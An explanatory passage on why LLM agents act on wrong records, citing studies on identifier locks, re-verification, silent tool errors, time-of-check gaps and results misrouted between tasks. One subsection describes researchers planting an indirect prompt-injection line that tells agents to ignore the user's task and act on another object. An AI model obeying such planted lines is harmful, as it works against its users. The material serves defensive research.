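One remedy is a lock, in which the program stores the first identifier and makes the agent use it for the rest of the task. In the test, the lock eliminated drift and kept the error rate below 9% at every action. But if the first identifier is wrong, the lock keeps the agent on the wrong record.

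The account-owner workflow is an example of the danger. The user wants the Northwind Global account, which belongs to Dana, but a similar account, Northwind Labs, belongs to Sam.

| Instruction | If the agent starts with the right account | If it starts with the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Pull up the Northwind Global account | finds Northwind Global | finds Northwind Labs |
| Add a call note to it | adds the note to Northwind Global | adds the note to Northwind Labs |
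| Update its renewal date | changes Northwind Global | changes Northwind Labs |
| Email that account's owner a summary | writes to Dana | writes to Sam |

One mistake leads to three wrong actions. The last one is especially hard to spot because the agent correctly identifies Sam as the owner of Northwind Labs, but Northwind Labs is the wrong account. A payment could go wrong in the same way if an agent opened the wrong supplier's record, because that supplier's bank details would still pass the IBAN test.

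The models rarely started with the wrong record, so Suresh Babu and Indukuri introduced the error themselves. They added a line to the task's history stating that the agent had already identified the account as, for example, Northwind Labs. In the runs with a lock, they also set the lock to that account. They excluded the 40 workflows that had no right answer and ran the other 160 on all eight models, for a total of 1,280 runs per method.

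| Method | Wrong actions | Needless questions | Fully correct workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| Re-verification by the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Re-verification by Nova Micro | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Re-verification with the answer key | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions. Its effect was greatest in workflows like the one with Dana and Sam, where the number rose from 61 to 1,011. Without the lock, agents usually ignored the planted line in these workflows, probably because the user had asked for Northwind Global by name and the planted identifier contained the word "labs". The planted line was more convincing in workflows where three records had the same name, and it led to 407 wrong actions without the lock and 630 with it.

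This is weaker evidence against locks than it first appears. The researchers had set the lock to the wrong record in every run, so no workflow could succeed with it. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that this setup partly determined the result, and they consider the finding to be the size of the effect and how much it varied between models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest increase in wrong actions, 8.5-fold, but mainly because it made only 52 without the lock. With the lock it made 442, fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (492) or Nova 2 Lite (498).

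When the agents found the first record themselves, it was usually right, and the lock improved their results. Whether a lock helps therefore depends on how often the first identifier is wrong. A lock makes most sense once something has confirmed the identifier, such as the user saying which Maria they mean.

### Working out the target again

Re-verification means working out the target again from the user's original request. In the test, the program did this before every action:

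1. It took the phrase with which the user had first described the record, such as "the Northwind Global enterprise account".
2. It sent this phrase and the full list of possible records to a model in a separate call, without the history of the task.
3. The model returned one identifier or the word "ambiguous".
4. If the identifier differed from the agent's, the program replaced the agent's identifier with the new one. If the answer was "ambiguous" or unreadable, the program changed nothing.

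The second model never saw the planted line, so the line couldn't mislead it. Wrong actions fell from 907 to 261 when the agent's own model did the checking, and to 189 when Nova Micro did. Nova Micro's check added about 0.3 seconds per action. As an agent without any defence, Nova Micro had made 208 wrong actions, more than any other model. For this task, reading the request without the planted line apparently mattered more than using a powerful model.

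The row with the answer key was meant to show the best possible result, but it isn't a strict upper limit because that method always corrected the agent to the main record, such as the account, even when the agent was supposed to act on the account's owner. A developer building such a check should have the program confirm the account and then look up its owner again.

Re-verification made the agents safer but not more successful. The share of fully correct workflows fell from 29.2% to 25.2%. Nova Micro's checks avoided 718 wrong actions, but needless questions rose by 1,313, from 743 to 2,056. That is about 1.8 more needless questions for each wrong action avoided, compared with 2.6 for the confidence gate, although the two tests used different tasks.

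The second model couldn't ask the user questions, so the extra questions must have come from the agents. Perhaps an agent saw that the corrected identifier differed from the one in the history, and asked which was right. That would be sensible, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri concede that calling such questions needless may be too harsh. Some of these workflows would succeed if a user answered the questions.

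They tested re-verification only with planted errors, so every run started with something to correct. In ordinary use, most identifiers will be right, and the second model can replace a right one with a wrong one. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 tasks start with the wrong identifier (all numbers here are invented). A check that corrects 80% of them fixes 24 tasks. If it also replaces the correct identifier in 2% of the other 970, it introduces about 19 new errors. The program could instead ask the user whenever the two identifiers differ. That would mean about 43 questions per 1,000 tasks, and it would avoid the 19 new errors if users answered correctly.

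Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend re-verification before high-risk actions, which would limit the number of questions. The program would also have to keep the description of the target up to date. If the user says halfway through the task that they meant the other Maria, a check against the original request would change the agent's correct identifier back to the wrong one.

The check also depends on a complete list of possible records. Suresh Babu and Indukuri always supplied one, but a real search may leave out the right record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) suggests that completeness matters a great deal. In one condition, each of 13 agents changed the wrong customer's account without comment in 11 to 20 of 87 conversations. With a complete lookup, 11 of the 13 did so at most twice. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also changed wrong accounts in a preliminary test, and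 a complete lookup eliminated those errors. Adding a sentence to the policy also eliminated them, but only because the agents stopped making any changes.

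## Do agents notice when a lookup returns a wrong answer?

Agents often don't notice when a lookup returns a wrong answer. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The agents also reported a problem in 27% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

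A wrong result that looks normal and carries no error message is a silent tool error. Re-verification offers little protection against it, because it works from the same records as the agent. Suppose a fault in the staff directory swaps the status of the two Marias:

```json
[
  { "person_id": "P-1047", "name": "Maria Silva", "status": "former contractor" },
  { "person_id": "P-1074", "name": "Maria Silva", "status": "current employee" }
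]
```

An agent that looks for the current employee and correctly copies the ID returned for her now gives the contractor access. A confidence gate would probably let the call through, because P-1074 fits the request better than P-1047.

### How a working search returns the wrong records

Silent errors don't require a broken system. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, describe services that ignore part of a query and still report success. They sent four versions of a query to one vendor's search service, which expects the seniority `vp` and a comma in the range for company size:

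| Seniority | Company size | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

When the range contained a hyphen, the service found the same number of records as it did with no range, so it had evidently ignored that filter. Given `vice_president`, it returned an empty list, which an agent can't distinguish from a correct answer that no such people exist.

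The same could happen in a staff directory. If an agent filters for the status "employee" but the directory uses only "current employee", the search may return both Marias or neither. If it returns both, an agent that assumes the filter worked may take the first record without reading the status. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this silent amplification, where a small limitation in a tool becomes a serious error because the agent treats incomplete output as complete evidence.

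Ordinary code can catch some of these faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a program that checks whether every record in a list matches the agent's filter. In a search for current employees, it would reject a list containing a former contractor. It wouldn't catch the swapped statuses, because the contractor's record would then match the filter, and it can't detect a record that the search left out.

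### How often agents accept false results

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models a calculator that returned wrong answers. The models often copied these answers and made up justifications for them. Most did better when warned that the tool could be wrong, and the models caught errors more easily on problems they could solve themselves.

Yang, Song and colleagues (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026) tested 14 newer models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code to do arithmetic. For each tool, they replaced the relevant part of a correct result with something false. They rewrote the search results for 418 factual questions, for example by naming a former German chancellor as the current one.

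The researchers measured how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer, both overall and on just the questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | False result adopted | Adopted although the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In a smaller test, the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did somewhat better but still adopted about half of the false search results.

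Agents were much less likely to adopt implausible answers. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, agents adopted it only 12.6% of the time. A wrong person ID is much more like the former chancellor's name than like "11", because it has the right format and belongs to a real person.

Incomplete results can do as much damage as false ones. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of the 2,100 runs with a fault ended in a confident answer that was wrong or unsupported. The rate was 15% when the system denied permission to read a file, but 38% when a tool returned only part of the data. The 38% is probably an underestimate, because the fault didn't change the result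 in about a quarter of those runs.

In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, which seems a little harsh, since the agent correctly added up the rows it had. But the user still gets a wrong number with no warning. An agent would face the same problem if a directory returned only one of two Marias. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once.

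### Agents that notice may still go ahead

An agent can recognise that something is wrong and use the result anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had adopted a false calculation. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user. Excluding Meta's Muse Glimmer, which gave far more warnings than the others, the figure was 1.5%.

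Kraishan's 59% may understate how often agents noticed, because it depends on what they wrote after seeing the result. An agent that had doubts but didn't mention them counted as not noticing, though unspoken doubts don't help the person who gets the wrong booking.

The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with versions from the same families that answer without a long reasoning phase. The reasoning models noticed problems about 9 percentage points less often and changed their next action more often, but they recovered no better. But when Kaynar and colleagues had the same agents act without writing out their reasoning first, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 17% to 26%. The results conflict most directly for Qwen, whose reasoning models mentioned fewer problems in Kraishan's test but adopted fewer false results in Yang and colleagues'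 test. Perhaps they resolved some doubts in reasoning that Kraishan's measure didn't include.

In Kraishan's study, agents left the simulated system in the same state after a silent error as in a fault-free run 60% of the time, close to the 63% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads changes its report but not its actions. A wrong identifier can change its actions, because the agent passes it directly to the tool that carries them out.

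### Why a wrong identifier is harder to notice than a wrong fact

All 14 models in Yang and colleagues' test had learned in training that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several still answered "Albert II", the name of a monkey, after reading false search results. A wrong ID is harder to notice, because models don't learn in training which ID belongs to Maria Silva. If the directory wrongly returns P-1074 for her, nothing in the ID itself reveals the error.

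Agents would probably accept false identifiers more often than false facts. In the same test, they adopted false answers more often about facts that change quickly than about facts that never change, and more often about papers published after the models' training data ended than about older papers. A company's person IDs are an extreme case, because the model has never seen them.

Some signs that a model has received a wrong fact may be absent when it receives a wrong identifier. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models, and these almost perfectly distinguished whether a model had just received a correct or a false calculation. The models could do most of these calculations themselves, so a wrong result conflicted with something they could work out. There is no reason to expect the same signal when a model reads one unfamiliar ID instead of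 another.

The 68% for web search therefore isn't an estimate of how often agents act on wrong records. If the directory is the agent's only source and nothing contradicts it, accepting its answer is reasonable, and the acceptance rate could be close to 100%. How often the agent acts on a wrong record would then depend on how often the directory is wrong. These experiments can't measure that, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves.

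Agents have a chance of noticing a wrong answer when the task contains other clues. Kraishan's tasks, which include travel booking, trading and support tickets, are closer to office work than the factual questions are. In some of them, a false value conflicted with something the agent had already seen, such as a stock symbol that didn't match the company the user had asked about. If a request names "Maria Silva from accounting" and the directory returns a lift mechanic, the agent has a similar clue.

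### Telling the agent to be careful

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions on six models. One told the agent to compare results with its own knowledge and the task, another to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, and the third to report conflicts to the user. These are the results for web search:

| Instruction | False results adopted | Accuracy with correct results |
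|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% | 93.3% |

Telling agents to verify worked better for code execution, where adoption of wrong results fell from 40% to 30%. But that instruction applies when the agent sees a conflict, and a false ID usually doesn't create one. For the same reason, comparing results with the model's own knowledge would be even less useful for catching false IDs.

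Labels on the search results had small effects. Agents adopted 70% of the false results labeled as low reliability, compared with 75% of those labeled as high reliability. Further training also helped only a little. The most successful method taught models to prefer answers that resisted false results. Its largest improvement was 4.7 percentage points, which came with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy when the results were correct.

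Kraishan told models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. This made no measurable difference, but Kraishan tried it on only one pair of models. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. This reduced wrong or unsupported answers from 17% to 14% overall, but not when the tool returned partial data. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to apply the instruction.

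### Looking the record up by its ID

A more specific check is a reverse lookup. The agent originally searched by name and got an ID, so the check starts with the ID and retrieves the person:

1. The program takes P-1074 from the proposed `grant_access` call.
2. It fetches the full record for P-1074 with a tool that reads one record at a time, such as `get_person("P-1074")`.
3. Ordinary code compares the name, role and status in that record with what the user asked for.
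4. If they conflict, the program holds the call and the agent asks the user.

If the status was wrong only in the search results, the full record still lists P-1074 as a former contractor, so step 3 catches the error. The check also catches some of the agent's own mistakes, such as swapping two digits in an ID and getting the ID of someone with a different name.

*When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) includes written rules of this kind for customer-service agents. Before changing anything, the agent must read the target record, check its status, and look up every other record the call refers to. The rules came from an analysis of retail tasks, in which successful runs used reading tools about 2.5 times on average and failed runs about 1.1 times. This doesn't prove that extra reading prevents errors, since harder tasks may cause agents both to read less and to fail. Another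 rule requires every ID to come from a tool's output, not from memory or the user's claims. That rule protects against invented IDs, but it wouldn't catch P-1074, because the directory did return it.

If the comparison checks only the name, it can't distinguish between two people called Maria Silva. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a better rule from medicine, which requires an agent to restate at least the patient's name and date of birth before it writes to a medical record. This would usually catch a mix-up between two Maria Silvas, since they are unlikely to share a date of birth.

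The request also has to contain a detail to check the record against. "Give Maria Silva access to the Lisbon office" includes a name but no role, department or status, so a program that accepts only current employees relies on an assumption about what the user meant. With "Maria Silva from accounting", the program can check the department, but it has to allow for different wording, because a strict comparison would reject the right person if her record lists "Finance".

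### A second query can repeat the error

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) distinguishes whether an agent checks an answer from whether the check returns good evidence. Agents in the study answered questions about data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and the table changed the tool's answer but left the table correct. In one example, the highest revenue, $450,000, belonged to Store B, but the agent saw it next to Store A. As with the swapped Marias, every value looks reasonable and only the link between them is wrong, so checking whether $450,000 is a plausible amount wouldn't reveal the error.

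In Tao and Yin's main test of GPT-5.4 mini, false results lowered the share of correct answers by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent. They then tried several remedies with Claude Haiku 4.5. A single attempt succeeded in 89% of tasks with a false result. Starting again from scratch and using the second answer raised this to 100%, while asking the agent to check its first answer during the second attempt raised it only to 90%. That difference may come partly from the automatic scoring, because human graders found both methods equally good on a sample of 20 tasks.

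The second attempt worked so well because the program falsified only one result, and later queries could return correct data. To test this explanation, Tao and Yin took 24 tasks from three public tables and controlled what the agent saw the second time. When the second result was correct, agents that started again were right in all 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47 of 48. When the second result was also false, both methods failed in all 48 runs.

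In a larger test, the program could also falsify the later results. Tao and Yin found 101 runs out of 1,572 in which the agent made a genuine check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned false data. An auditor who saw only that the agent had checked its answer would have wrongly trusted it.

Tao and Yin distinguish three ways in which a check can be independent of the original result:

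- The agent doesn't simply reread or copy the first result.
- It obtains the new result through a fresh action, such as another query.
- The new result comes from a different source of data.

Their tasks gave agents no way to check against a different source, so even the successful checks couldn't have found an error in the tables themselves. For the two Marias, how useful each check is depends on where the error is. The table below is a worked example that assumes the payroll system normally keeps its own data.

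| Where the error is | Repeating the search | Looking up P-1074 in the directory | Looking up P-1074 in payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first reply was garbled | finds it | finds it | finds it |
| The search index has the statuses swapped, but the full records are correct | repeats it | finds it | finds it |
| The directory's full records are wrong | repeats it | repeats it | finds it |
| The directory and payroll both copied a wrong entry from a personnel file | repeats it | repeats it | repeats it |

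Before using a second system to check the first, a developer should find out where its data comes from. If payroll imports its list of people from the directory every night, it can't independently confirm what the directory returns. Two systems for paying suppliers may likewise have copied a supplier's bank details from the same invoice, which matters even more if an outsider forged it.

The agent must also be able to identify the person reliably in the second source. If payroll doesn't use the directory's IDs, an agent that searches it by name may again find two Maria Silvas. Searching by a shared field, such as a work email address, avoids this if the field is correct in both systems.

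If the two sources disagree, the program should hold the call and ask the user, as with re-verification. Checks also take time. In Tao and Yin's test, one attempt took about 17 seconds on average, and methods with a second attempt took 34 to 40 seconds. That delay may be acceptable when issuing a door pass for tomorrow, but less so when a customer is waiting for a booking.

### Monitors that compare tool outputs

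A separate program can monitor the agent and compare its answer with what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs, recalculates totals where it can, and uses a language model to check whether the answer still addresses the question. If a check fails, the monitor sends the agent instructions on what to correct. A stronger model also supervises the agent's steps after a tool returns an error. Together, these measures raised correct answers from 46% to 56% of runs and reduced wrong or unsupported ones from 17% to 11%.

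The monitor was much less effective when tools returned partial data: wrong or unsupported answers fell only from 38% to 32%. In 224 of the 324 runs it never intervened, because no visible error had occurred. An answer calculated from incomplete rows also matches the rows the agent received. Similarly, the monitor would accept P-1074 because the directory returned it, although it would catch P-1075 if no tool had returned that ID. To catch a false record, a monitor has to compare outputs from different sources, such as the status of P-1074 in the directory and in payroll.

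Agents can also detect an error and still fail if they are left to decide what to do about it. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, added a checker that made agents notice false values and fetch the data again more often, but their final success rate improved only slightly. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* compares several responses to a suspicious result. Without protection, agents gave wrong answers in 74% of cases. Attaching a warning reduced this only to 70%, even though the agents became less confident and many mentioned the warning. Also telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced it to 18%, with large differences between models. When the program withheld the value, 1.7% of answers were wrong.

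An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues also suggests this. They varied only what a faulty tool returned. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

For the door system, the program could therefore hide both person IDs when the directory and payroll disagree, and return a message that it can't confirm which record is right. This is safer than showing the agent P-1074 with a warning. Hiding results makes most sense when the check is a firm rule, such as rejecting a record that plainly fails the filter. When the program in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* uses a learned check, which can be wrong, it only warns the agent.

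With this protection, 21% of answers were still wrong, down from 90%, in a test on nine real services whose documentation had one altered filter name. Agents improved by declining to answer, not by finding the correct value, so the user or another source still has to identify the right Maria.

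## What happens when a correct result is out of date or belongs to another task?

An agent can take a wrong action even when its lookup returned a correct answer, because the record may change before the agent acts or a software fault may deliver the answer to a different task. In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents genuine results from other tasks, and on average 65% of runs ended with a wrong change to the simulated system. The rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

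### The gap between the check and the action

Suppose Maria Silva's contract ends at 17:00 today, and the agent is arranging her access for tomorrow:

1. At 16:59:58, the agent looks up P-1047, and the directory correctly returns "current employee".
2. At 17:00:00, the contract ends, and the directory changes her status.
3. At 17:00:01, the agent calls `grant_access` for P-1047.

The agent has the right Maria and has copied her ID correctly, but its result is out of date. The door system accepts the call because it has no information about contracts. This is usually less of a problem with hotel bookings. If another guest takes the last room after the agent's search, the hotel's own system has a record of that and returns an error. An out-of-date result is most dangerous when one system holds the fact that the agent checked and another carries out the action.

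Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. It's an old problem in ordinary software, where an attacker may swap a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied the problem in agents. Between an agent's two calls, a language model has to read the first result and write the next call, which took nearly two seconds in the paper's measurements.

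Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from tasks in AgentDojo, an older test with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. They kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and didn't involve prompt injection. They then checked each task's reference solution by hand for a call that reads something and a later call that relies on it being unchanged, and found this pattern in 56 of the 66.

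That count measures how common the pattern is, not how often it causes harm. Almost any task in which an agent looks something up and then acts on it would fit the pattern. Whether the record changes in those two seconds depends on the system and on who else is using it.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies with GPT-4o, which is now an old model:

- **Rewriting the request:** a model rephrases the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state right before acting. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
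- **Monitoring the calls:** a program stops the agent when it is about to use a risky pair of tools. GPT-4o chose the risky pairs from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions and only 14% of the agent's own vulnerable plans.
- **Fusing two tools:** a single tool performs the check and the action, so the model doesn't have to read and write in between. In the messaging tasks, this cut the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

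With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs, and the gap shrank from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the 66 tasks. It may include only the vulnerabilities that the monitor found, since a monitor that catches 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight, or 12% of 66.

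The problem also affects agents that use a web browser, because a page can change after the agent plans an action but before it clicks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a later study that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents.

### Why a shorter gap still leaves a risk

If other people change a record at random, on average λ times per second, the probability of at least one change during a gap of *t* seconds is

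1 − *e*^(−λ*t*).

For short gaps, this is roughly λ*t*, so shortening the gap by 95% cuts the risk by about 95%. Suppose a hotel's room availability changes once every ten minutes on average.

| Gap | What happens during it | Chance that availability changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 seconds | a fused tool makes its second call | 0.01% |
| 1.77 seconds | the model reads the result and writes the next call | 0.3% |
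| 10 minutes | the agent waits for the user to confirm | 63% |

Waiting for the user to reply adds far more risk here than the model's delay, so an agent should repeat its check after the reply. The formula also assumes that changes happen at random, but an attacker who can see the agent's lookup may be able to time a change to fall within even a very short gap.

A drawback of fusing tools is that the model no longer sees the first result before the action takes place. If a developer fused `search_people` with `grant_access`, ordinary code would have to choose between the two Marias. It would be safer to let the agent or the user choose P-1047 first, then fuse a check of her status with the grant.

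### Acting only if nothing has changed

To close the gap completely, the system that holds the record has to check it and act in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. Lilienthal and Hong list atomic operations among the classic defences. A common form uses a version number that goes up whenever the record changes:

1. The lookup returns P-1047 with version number 12.
2. The program around the agent adds "expected version: 12" to the `grant_access` call.
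3. The receiving system compares 12 with the record's current version, and lets nobody change the record while it does so.
4. If the version is still 12, the system grants access. If it is now 13, the system returns an error, and the agent looks the record up again.

This turns a stale result into a visible error, which the agent is more likely to notice.

The check can be too strict. If someone corrects Maria's phone number, her version number goes up and the system rejects a valid call. A condition such as "grant only if the status is current employee" avoids this, but the developer has to know in advance which fields matter. The check also requires one system to hold both the record and the permission. If the door system has to look up Maria's status in a separate staff directory, her status could change in the short time between the lookup and the grant.

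A booking system can instead hold a room for a few minutes while the user decides. Like a lock on the record, the hold stops anyone else from taking the room, but the hotel may lose another customer if the user declines.

A check that is correct when the agent grants door access can be out of date by the time the pass is used. The pass is for tomorrow at 9:00, and Maria's contract might end tonight. According to Rashidi, checking authorisation once and then trusting it forever is a common cause of several security problems in agents. The company would need to cancel future passes when a contract ends, or have the door check Maria's status when she arrives.

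### How a result reaches the wrong task

A result can also be misbound, meaning it is genuine but comes from another task or situation. In an example from Zhi and colleagues, one task checks the status of order 1837 and another is supposed to cancel order 2941. The status of order 1837 reaches the second task, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

This can happen because the software that runs agents often stores results or handles several users at once. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes a fault of this kind in the TypeScript software kit for the Model Context Protocol. The fault occurs like this:

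1. Each client, the program that sends an agent's requests to the server, numbers its requests 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Client A sends its request number 3. The server notes that the reply to number 3 should go to A.
3. Before the server replies, client B sends its own request number 3. The server overwrites the note with B's connection.
4. The server finishes A's request and sends the reply to B.

Client B is waiting for a reply numbered 3, so nothing looks wrong. If A had looked up the former contractor and B the employee, B's agent would receive P-1074 in what looks like the answer to its own search.

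The fault can occur only when clients send requests at the same time to a server set up to reuse one connection object for all of them. Servers that create new objects for every request or session are not affected. Version 1.26.0 of the kit blocks reuse of the object and reports an error, so the fault no longer goes unnoticed.

OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public database of software faults, lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and gives the fault a severity of 7.1 out of 10. It rates the risk to confidentiality as high and the risk to data integrity as low. That seems reasonable if a person only sees someone else's data, but an agent may then change records based on what it received.

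The fault also affected software built on the kit. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that versions of the mcp-handler package before 1.1.0 could be used with the faulty kit, which could cause clients to share login information as well as tool results.

Zhi and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report about LangGraph.js, a library for building agents. In that case, saved data from one conversation got into another and affected later tool calls.

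Developers have described similar problems on the forum of LangChain, the company behind the library. A reply in *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams* attributes leaks between simultaneous runs to a list that the runs share when each should have its own copy. In juancarlos_la's *Agent with Checkpointer Reusing Tool Results in Continuing Conversations*, an agent with saved data answered a new question with an earlier tool result, but it used an older model, from early 2024. These reports don't show how often such faults occur or how often an agent acts on the wrong result.

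### What agents do with a result from another task

Zhi and colleagues built a benchmark called ReplayBench to test this. Each test has four steps:

1. An agent carries out a first task, such as checking whether it may share one file, and gets a genuine result.
2. A program stores that result without changing it.
3. An agent working on a second task, about a different file, receives the stored result.
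4. The agent continues, and a separate program checks whether it changed the wrong thing.

The experiment covered eight models, three frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and seven kinds of work, with ten runs of each combination. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a wrong change. The banking and identity columns are averages over the three frameworks, calculated from the published results.

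| Model | All seven kinds of work | Banking | Identity and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.7% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% | 73% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% | 67% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% | 20% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 64.9% | 70% | 78% |

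Identity and access, the area closest to Maria's door pass, had the highest average of the seven. The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation in the results, and the choice of framework accounted for less than 1%. The framework still mattered in some cases. In the email tasks, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash made no errors in one framework and failed every run in another.

The agents could have noticed the mismatch, since the user's request in the published email example names attachment B, while the stored result contains the file name and ID of attachment A. But the request also allows the agent to act on an approved ID it can already see if its own check is still in progress, so sending attachment A is arguably allowed. Error rates would probably be lower for an ordinary request such as "check attachment B and send it", although Claude Opus 5 avoided nearly all of these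 errors even with the permissive wording.

Ten runs also give only a rough estimate. When Zhi and colleagues increased the number of runs to 30, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 80% to 93% for email and from 70% to 87% for file sharing. Qwen3.8-Max's error rate for file sharing rose from 0% to 7%.

### Results about the right record can also mislead

In three other kinds of ReplayBench test, the result is about the right record but no longer applies. The approval may be out of date, the agent may already have acted on it, or it may arrive at the wrong point in the task, such as after a cancellation.

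Agents did even worse on these tests. Zhi and colleagues ran the three kinds of test on file sharing with all eight models and three frameworks, for a total of 72 combinations. In 64 of them, every run ended in an error. Several of the eight exceptions involved Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.8-Max had rejected every result about the wrong file in the original ten-run tests, but it failed every run here. It may have been comparing file names or IDs without checking whether the approval was still valid.

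Zhi and colleagues also report an average error rate of 98.9% for the full benchmark of 19 kinds of work. That figure comes from GPT-5.5 in one framework, LlamaIndex, so it doesn't describe agents in general.

### Which warnings helped

In another set of tests, GPT-5.5 received an approval for the wrong file along with different clues that it shouldn't rely on that approval.

| Situation | Runs in which it shared the wrong file |
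|---|---|
| No change since the approval | 100% |
| The file's state had changed, but nothing mentioned the approval | 100% |
| The result included details showing that it was very old | 60% |
| A notice stated that the earlier authorisation was no longer valid because someone had revoked it | 20% |

An explicit notice of the revocation helped most, but it wasn't reliable. In one failed run, the agent shared the file without mentioning the revocation. Details about the result's age made no difference when the result was moderately old. For Maria, a message such as "access approval revoked at 17:00" would probably work better than a new date in her record, though this test covered only one model and one kind of work.

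GPT-5.5 was somewhat better at rejecting results from unrelated tasks, but not consistently. It never acted on the result of a calendar check in the email tasks, but in file sharing it accepted the result of a payee check in every run. The similarity of the two objects' names had no clear effect, so the danger isn't limited to IDs that look alike, such as P-1047 and P-1074.

### Agents that resist injected instructions may still accept the wrong result

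Zhi and colleagues compared misbound results with indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in content the agent reads. They took the same result from the other task and added a line telling the agent to ignore the user's task and act on the other object. The table gives the error rates without and with that line.

| Model | Email, result alone | Email, with instruction | Files, result alone | Files, with instruction |
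|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 did better when the result also contained a hostile instruction, which seems to have served as a warning. In one run, DeepSeek recognised and rejected the instruction, then checked the correct attachment again. Without the instruction, the result contained nothing suspicious, and the agent acted on it. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would also miss such a result.

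### Three ways to check whether a result still applies

Zhi and colleagues tested three defences in a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. None of the defences relies on the model to detect a problem.

**Call-ID binding** checks whether a result answers the lookup that the agent is waiting for:

1. The gateway gives each lookup its own call ID.
2. When a result arrives, the gateway compares its call ID with that of the pending lookup.
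3. If they differ, the gateway withholds the result, so the agent never sees it.

**One-shot tickets** limit each result to a single action:

1. The gateway attaches a ticket to the result, valid for one change in one session.
2. The agent's action has to include the ticket.
3. The gateway rejects the action if the ticket comes from another session or if the agent has already used it.

**State epochs** check whether the record has changed in an important way:

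1. The gateway keeps a number for each record, and raises it after events such as a revocation, a cancellation or a completed action.
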